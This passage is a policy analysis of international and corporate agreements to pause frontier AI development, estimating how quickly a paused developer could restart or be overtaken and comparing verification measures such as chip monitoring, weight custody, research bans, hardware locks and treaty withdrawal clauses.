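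A milder scenario, with a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, has the opposite problem. Each country would readily resume racing, but it gains so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only about three days at the base cost of monitoring. At half that cost, it lasts 5.3 months. The model therefore supports a long agreement only when governments consider a race dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that they would refuse to rejoin it.

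The ability to restart quickly is also dangerous because inspectors can make mistakes, which the game leaves out. A country that could resume within days might start a race because inspectors misread a data center. A short wait for confirmation would reduce that risk but leave less time to respond. A country could also threaten to restart in order to extract concessions, as North Korea apparently did in 2008.

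### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He is the sole author of this working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. Readers can verify the catch-up formula by hand, but the exact dates also depend on the simulations.

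Some assumptions make the base case look too favorable. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes the follower would have twelve months to respond throughout the pause, even though the leader's compute is also growing. When he lets that window shrink and treats a year's worth of progress as decisive, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 12.4. He also assumes each country would get half the control in a race, though he thinks a country with a head start would probably win more. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperation and the limit would fall to 10.8 months. At 60%, it would fall to 2.9 months.

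The definition of a successful breakout is also open to dispute. Gan considers the leader's position lost once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. Yet in his simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout is therefore dangerous in this scenario only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centers. If it can't, a leader with a strong research program has much more time than these dates imply.

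An agreement would also be more likely to last if both countries committed to the same safety research and could verify it. Cooperation would then be safer and therefore worth more, and the limit would move to 25.5 months. Gan's game covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew an agreement might have more reason to keep it.

The length of the scenario makes little difference to the limit, which would be 19.1 months if the leader needed 36 months at full speed instead of 18. The growth rate of compute matters far more. If compute doubled every three months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. The finding that the window shrinks is better supported than any of the dates, because it holds in every variant Gan tried that starts with a window.

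### How large the lead is now

Published estimates mostly agree with the six-month lead in the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On the same index, it finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

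How far open-weight models trail the leading ones depends on the skill tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on computer security tests, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind in general ability. CAISI, the American government's AI evaluation center, judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 attracted wide attention in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios also reported that GLM-5.2 could match a much newer Anthropic model at working independently, which suggests a shorter lag on that skill.

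Two reports from October 2026 show how much the measured lead can depend on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. But later that month, the company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its own index so that tests that were private or had hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader then grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

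The lead could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation might cause Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind.

All the estimates in months measure the raw lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard needs to reach today's best performance, a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and help from AI itself. If the leader pauses, its performance stays at today's best, so the forward-looking gap is how long it stays ahead. No frontier developer has paused long enough for anyone to measure it.

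To give an idea of the uncertainty, the table uses Gan's simple formula to convert Epoch AI's shortest, average and longest Chinese lags into catch-up times, depending on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

| Raw lead | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 14 months | 14 | 19 | 28 |

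A paused leader with a seven-month lead could thus stay ahead for anywhere from seven months to over a year, and nobody has measured the share that would narrow this range. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 was short by comparison, so it can have reduced the United States' lead over China only slightly.

An American company that pauses alone has rivals closer to it than China is. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was best in three of the nine tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two. Each company has its own large research program and depends much less on copying than Gan's follower does. When companies are this close, one that pauses for even a few months could lose its place at the front.

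## Ways to make AI restraint harder to undo

A developer that keeps its chips, weights and staff can resume within days, so its rivals have little to rely on except its word. It could reassure them more by giving up something it needs to resume, or by putting it under someone else's control. The restart time depends on whichever missing part takes longest to recover, so one measure that takes two years to reverse delays a restart longer than several that take two months each. The shorter measures are still useful in case the longer one fails.

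Some measures lengthen the breakout time but not the restart time. A developer with a quarter of its former chips can resume work the same day, but will take longer to reach a dangerous capability.

### Chips

The mildest measure is to keep chips where others can monitor them. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would give states 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared, monitored sites. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used,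 and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Monitoring warns other states of a restart but adds almost nothing to the time it takes. By MIRI's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the banned level of training compute in under three hours. At that rate, a run using 100 times that level would take about 12 days. A government that expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did at Yongbyon, might finish such a run before other governments had agreed on a response.

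Inspectors could also disable a site by requiring slow connections between its chips, and engineers might need a few weeks to rewire it. A cap on the number of chips would instead lengthen the breakout time, since a developer with a quarter of the chips does research half as fast under Gan's square-root rule. The draft treaty would also let the United States and China limit chip production, so that nobody could stockpile chips for rapid development later.

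Destroying chips has a much larger effect. The MIRI paper estimates that if the world scrapped both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to resume development. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the factories survived, they could replace the chips, probably after a delay of one to three years.

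Destroying every AI chip would be expensive, since 100,000 H100s alone were worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and it would also end the services that run on the chips. The paper proposes monitoring for these reasons, although it acknowledges that monitoring leaves a shorter breakout time.

### Weights

Deleting weights adds at most about half a year to the time needed to undo a pause, and it can't set anyone back further than the best model whose weights are already public. The draft treaty would leave existing public models in use and ban only large additional training runs on them, above 10²³ operations.

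Joint custody is a milder alternative. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key into, say, five shares, so that any three of them can rebuild it. It gives the shares to different holders and erases its own copies. It then cannot load the model unless three holders agree, but it can still train a replacement:

restart time = min(time to persuade the keyholders, time to retrain)

If retraining takes six months, keyholders who never agree to unlock the old model delay developers by only six months. Custody is therefore more useful alongside a limit on chips, which makes retraining slower. Custody also suits only models that are out of use, because a model that serves customers has to be loaded onto many chips, where an employee might copy it.

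### Research

Limits on research keep the breakout time from shrinking while the chips are idle, but they don't change the restart time. If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, then after three years a training run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate cited by MIRI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

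The draft treaty would ban research on more efficient training, on training spread across small unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list. The proposal's main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone creates it, even outside the government. Courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional, because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979.

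A government could repeal a research ban quickly, but researchers would still have to do the work they had missed, so part of the delay would outlast the ban. The ban would also hold back some harmless science. The treaty exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but officials would have to decide which work counts as research on general methods.

### Staff

Anthropic moved technical employees to safety and security work in November 2026 and can move them back in a day. Reassignment adds a significant delay, of up to about a year, only if most of those employees leave.

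Relatively few people develop the most advanced AI. MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. The treaty they propose would let American and Chinese officials interview such people and keep track of where they worked. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists. Paying all 5,000 an assumed $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. However, a rival government might offer more, and it would be hard to stop researchers from thinking about algorithms at home.

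### Legal permission

A company can change its own policy the same day it announces the change. A statute is harder to undo because a legislature has to vote. Under a licensing law, no training run may begin until a regulator approves it, so stopping is the default. The draft treaty would go further by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between its two thresholds.

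These delays can be shorter than they look. A president may be able to waive rules in an emergency, as with American nuclear testing, and a government that wants to resume development can direct its own regulator to allow it. A treaty involves other governments in the decision, but nearly all treaties let a state leave.

### How states leave treaties

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight agreements on weapons and the environment and finds none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most exit terms in these agreements concern a single state that wants to leave early. The table shows six of the eight.

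| Agreement | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
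| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Nobody |

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also has an unusual condition that keeps a state at war bound until the war ends. An AI agreement could copy this condition to block withdrawal during war, when it is most tempting.

For an agreement that caps the compute used in training, Finke recommends requiring members to give four months' notice before withdrawing. A state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a frontier training run and start building a data center, and members would need to be free to resume before it overtook them. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of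 notice periods in 86 agreements studied earlier by the political scientists Koremenos and Nau.

The figure is cautious because members would probably start with better models and more chips than the outsider, so they could begin somewhat later. The figure also depends on Finke's assumption that members could neither prevent nor predict the outsider's expansion. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause.

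The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing state must spend that year handing over or destroying its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. A state that complied would face a very long breakout time. But a government leaving to build powerful AI is unlikely to give these up first, so the clause would mainly give the remaining members grounds to act against a state that refused.

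Finke also wants his proposed agreement to expire after five years unless its members adopt conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two more years. He acknowledges that developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand.

### What each measure adds

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a large developer or a state with a strong AI industry.

| Measure | Added delay | Who can reverse it | Main cost | Can one party do it alone? |
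|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored sites | None, but gives warning | The host state | Inspectors may learn secrets | Yes, if it admits outsiders |
| Slow connections between chips | Weeks | Whoever controls the site | Less useful data centers | Yes, if outsiders can check |
| Cap on chips | None to restart; a quarter of the chips doubles breakout time | Anyone who can buy or rent more | Slower research, fewer services | Yes, but it falls behind |
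| Destruction of chips | One to three years; a decade or more if the chip industry goes too | Nobody quickly | Billions of dollars and lost services | Its own chips only |
| Chip locks with several keys | Until keyholders agree or someone gets around the lock | The keyholders | Risk of sabotage or misuse | With a trustee; rivals' keys need a treaty |
| Deletion of weights | About half a year | The developer, by retraining | The model and its revenue | Yes |
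| Joint custody of weights | Up to about half a year | The keyholders, or the developer by retraining | The model cannot be sold | Yes, with outside keyholders |
| Limits on research | None to restart, but breakout time shrinks less | The legislature | Lost science, limits on speech | A state can, but work continues abroad |
| Reassignment of staff | Days, or up to a year if they leave | The employer, or the staff themselves | Salaries and lost work | Yes |
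| Statute or licence | Months, or days under emergency powers | The legislature, sometimes the executive | Slower approval of harmless work | A state can |
| Treaty notice | Four to 12 months if respected | Any member willing to break it | Slower answer to outsiders | No |

A company acting alone has options that OpenAI and Anthropic did not use in 2026. It could delete an unreleased model, place a model in joint custody, or sign a contract that lets outside evaluators stop a training run. These steps would bind the company even if its executives changed their minds, but they would not bind its competitors. A company that sold its chips could still rent others.

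A government can bind all its companies at once, which removes the domestic competition that made Anthropic unwilling to keep its pledge. But it cannot stop foreign companies from catching up. Limits on global chip production and locks that rivals hold keys to require an agreement between governments.

### Locks built into the chips

Under most agreements, inspectors can only report a violation, and other states then respond with protests, sanctions or force. Finke contrasts these with agreements whose members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member can halt another's work by withholding its key. A violator then has to bypass the lock as well as face the other states' response.

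The most developed proposal for such locks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the report. Each AI chip gets a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against a set of rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can load new rules without replacing the hardware.

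Suppose the rules allow unlimited service to customers but no training run above an agreed size. If a developer starts a larger run, the guarantee processor detects it and the chips stop exchanging the data the run needs. The parties could add a licence that expires every 30 days unless the United States and China both sign a renewal. If China left the agreement, the United States could withhold its signature, and the locked chips in China would stop within 30 days. China could do the same to American chips.

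*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the guarantee hardware into new chips and adding it to chips already in use. One option is to repurpose the network controller, which connects a chip to the others in its cluster. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), governments could require the hardware on every chip above a certain level of performance, or only for certain users and purposes. They would also have to decide whether to exempt the graphics chips in home computers, and whether to ban large clusters of chips that lack the hardware or only monitor them more closely.

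Nobody is known to have deployed a complete system of this kind. A November 2025 MIRI paper cited a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could withstand a capable state trying to avoid detection. The paper reported no known significant progress since then, so it counted the two to five years from its own date, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. Weaker versions might take only months. Adding locks to existing chips might take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

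Until then, an agreement would depend on inspectors inside the data centers. A software update could make some current chips report their location, but an owner who wanted to hide the chips could decline to install it.

It also matters who holds the keys. The draft MIRI treaty mentions remote deactivation, but gives the power to an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. China would therefore have to agree before Chinese chips could be switched off. The same rule applies to surprise inspections of suspected sites, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping a surprise inspection takes a three-quarters vote. Consensus makes the MIRI treaty's limits hard to loosen, but equally hard to enforce against the two countries that matter most. The treaty's notes mention a better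 arrangement, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters by itself. The draft omits it to keep deterrence to a minimum.

### Three designs compared

The MIRI treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow that progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. A third proposal, in an essay written shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026, would keep every developer at least two to three years from dangerous capabilities.

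| | MIRI draft treaty | *AI 2040: Plan A* | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use | Developers delete the strongest |
| Chips | Monitored sites, possible production limits | Tracked and monitored, and their number keeps growing | Capped, with the cap linked to the models allowed |
| Research | Banned where it leads toward superintelligence | Published, with limits on better algorithms | Banned where it makes AI more efficient |
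| Protection against breakout | Inspection, then sanctions or force | A covert project would be too small to keep up | A safety margin of two to three years |
| Main weakness | A state with working data centers could restart in days | Published discoveries also help cheats | Nobody can calculate the margin reliably |

Plan A begins with the United States and China. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check that it does so. In a summary from a podcast interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say verification is feasible because about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments can declare. They put the initial cost of monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

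The plan assumes that someone may cheat anyway. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. At the start of 2029 the world has the equivalent of about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much as open research. By Gan's square-root rule, it would work at about 1/14 of the speed. If superintelligence was a year away at full speed when the agreement took effect in 2030, the covert project would reach it in about 2044. One reader worked out roughly the same date from the scenario. The scenario used a more detailed model than this calculation, so the match may be partly luck.

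The estimate depends on what the covert project can learn from others. Plan A requires companies to publish their research and accepts that a covert project would see almost all of it. If published algorithms improved threefold a year, they would make up for a 200-fold shortage of compute in less than five years. The plan therefore tries to limit algorithmic progress and let models improve mainly through added compute, which a covert project can't copy.

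But a growing stock of chips also leaves less time to respond if the agreement fails. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of Lightcone, an organization that helped produce it, preferred instead to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance more slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project said in the same discussion that a much longer halt, which the scenario includes as Plan S, might be better than Plan A. But dismantling the chip industry carries the risk that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world with 200 million, could be decisive if there were no others.

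The monitoring system is still mostly a plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He adds that governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations, the inspectors and the hardware. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever happened, because the agreement slows the United States. The American slowdown explains why China might sign, but it is a weaker reason to cheat, since China would get it without a covert project and would risk losing it by running one.

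Like the Iran deal, the September proposal chooses a breakout time first and then sets limits to match. It counts two capabilities as dangerous, which are AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal puts the first only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's level would leave too short a breakout time. It suggests deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

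Deleting the leading models would not be enough to reach the target. The essay puts the best public models six to eight months behind the leading ones, so deletion would raise the breakout time to between a year and a half and just under three years. Chip limits would have to provide the rest. To extend the breakout time from one and a half years to three, they would have to slow a developer to half speed, which by Gan's rule means a quarter of the chips. The two limits can also substitute for each other. In the essay's example, allowing a stronger model and N chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model and 2N chips.

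The proposed target is three years because the estimate might be badly wrong, and if the real figure were one year, there would still be time to respond. That is a sensible way to allow for uncertainty, but AI has no formula comparable to the one for uranium enrichment, and the target could be off by more than that. The proposal would also let the supervising authority order further deletions if someone leaked a better training method. Those deletions would restore the margin, but developers who expected such orders would have a reason to hide copies.

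### Published methods and hidden copies

Nobody can recall a training method once it is public. All three designs deal with this by limiting chips as well, because someone who knows the method still needs chips to use it. The AI Futures Project also distinguishes ideas that spread through papers from advantages that don't, such as a huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Regulators could steer companies toward the second kind. Neither measure would be enough if somebody found a method that worked on a few hundred chips. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that limits on compute would fail in that case, so they want to ban the research itself.

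It is very hard to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A model with a trillion parameters fits on one or two ordinary storage drives, so an inspector who watches the company erase its servers can't rule out a copy hidden elsewhere. South Africa's destruction of its bomb drawings raised the same doubt, but inspectors could at least weigh its uranium. Whistleblowers might reveal a hidden copy, since several people would probably know about it. Inspectors would still be wise to assume that one copy survived when they calculate the breakout time. Its owner would need many chips to improve the model or use it at scale, so chip monitoring would still detect most of the activity that mattered.

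### Locks that fail on one side

Locks that a rival can close could also be used to attack or coerce a country. Anyone who stole the signing keys could shut down another country's AI services, and a government could threaten to withhold a renewal during a trade dispute. The parties could reduce the damage by limiting the locks to large training runs, so that hospitals and businesses kept their services. They could also give a third key to a neutral body and require any two of the three keys for a renewal. Neither country could then block a renewal alone, but the neutral body would decide when the two disagreed, and both governments would try to influence it.

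If one side secretly defeated the locks on its chips, the situation would be worse than having no locks, because that side could train AI while its rival could not. Random checks would help detect this. If a state had tampered with 1% of its chips, inspectors who tested 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. But a careful cheat would tamper with chips that inspectors didn't know about, so the checks work only if the original count was nearly complete. Researchers at MIRI think smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

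A party that cannot restart AI development also cannot retaliate if the other side cheats. In Gan's game, the threat of retaliation deters cheating, so every measure in this section that slows a restart weakens that deterrent unless both sides accept the same delay.

Locks could avoid part of this problem by treating the first violator and the victim differently. The rules might normally require both countries' signatures to resume, but release one country's chips at once if the neutral body found that the other had cheated. The neutral body would need good evidence, because a false finding would start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. It would also have to decide within the response window.
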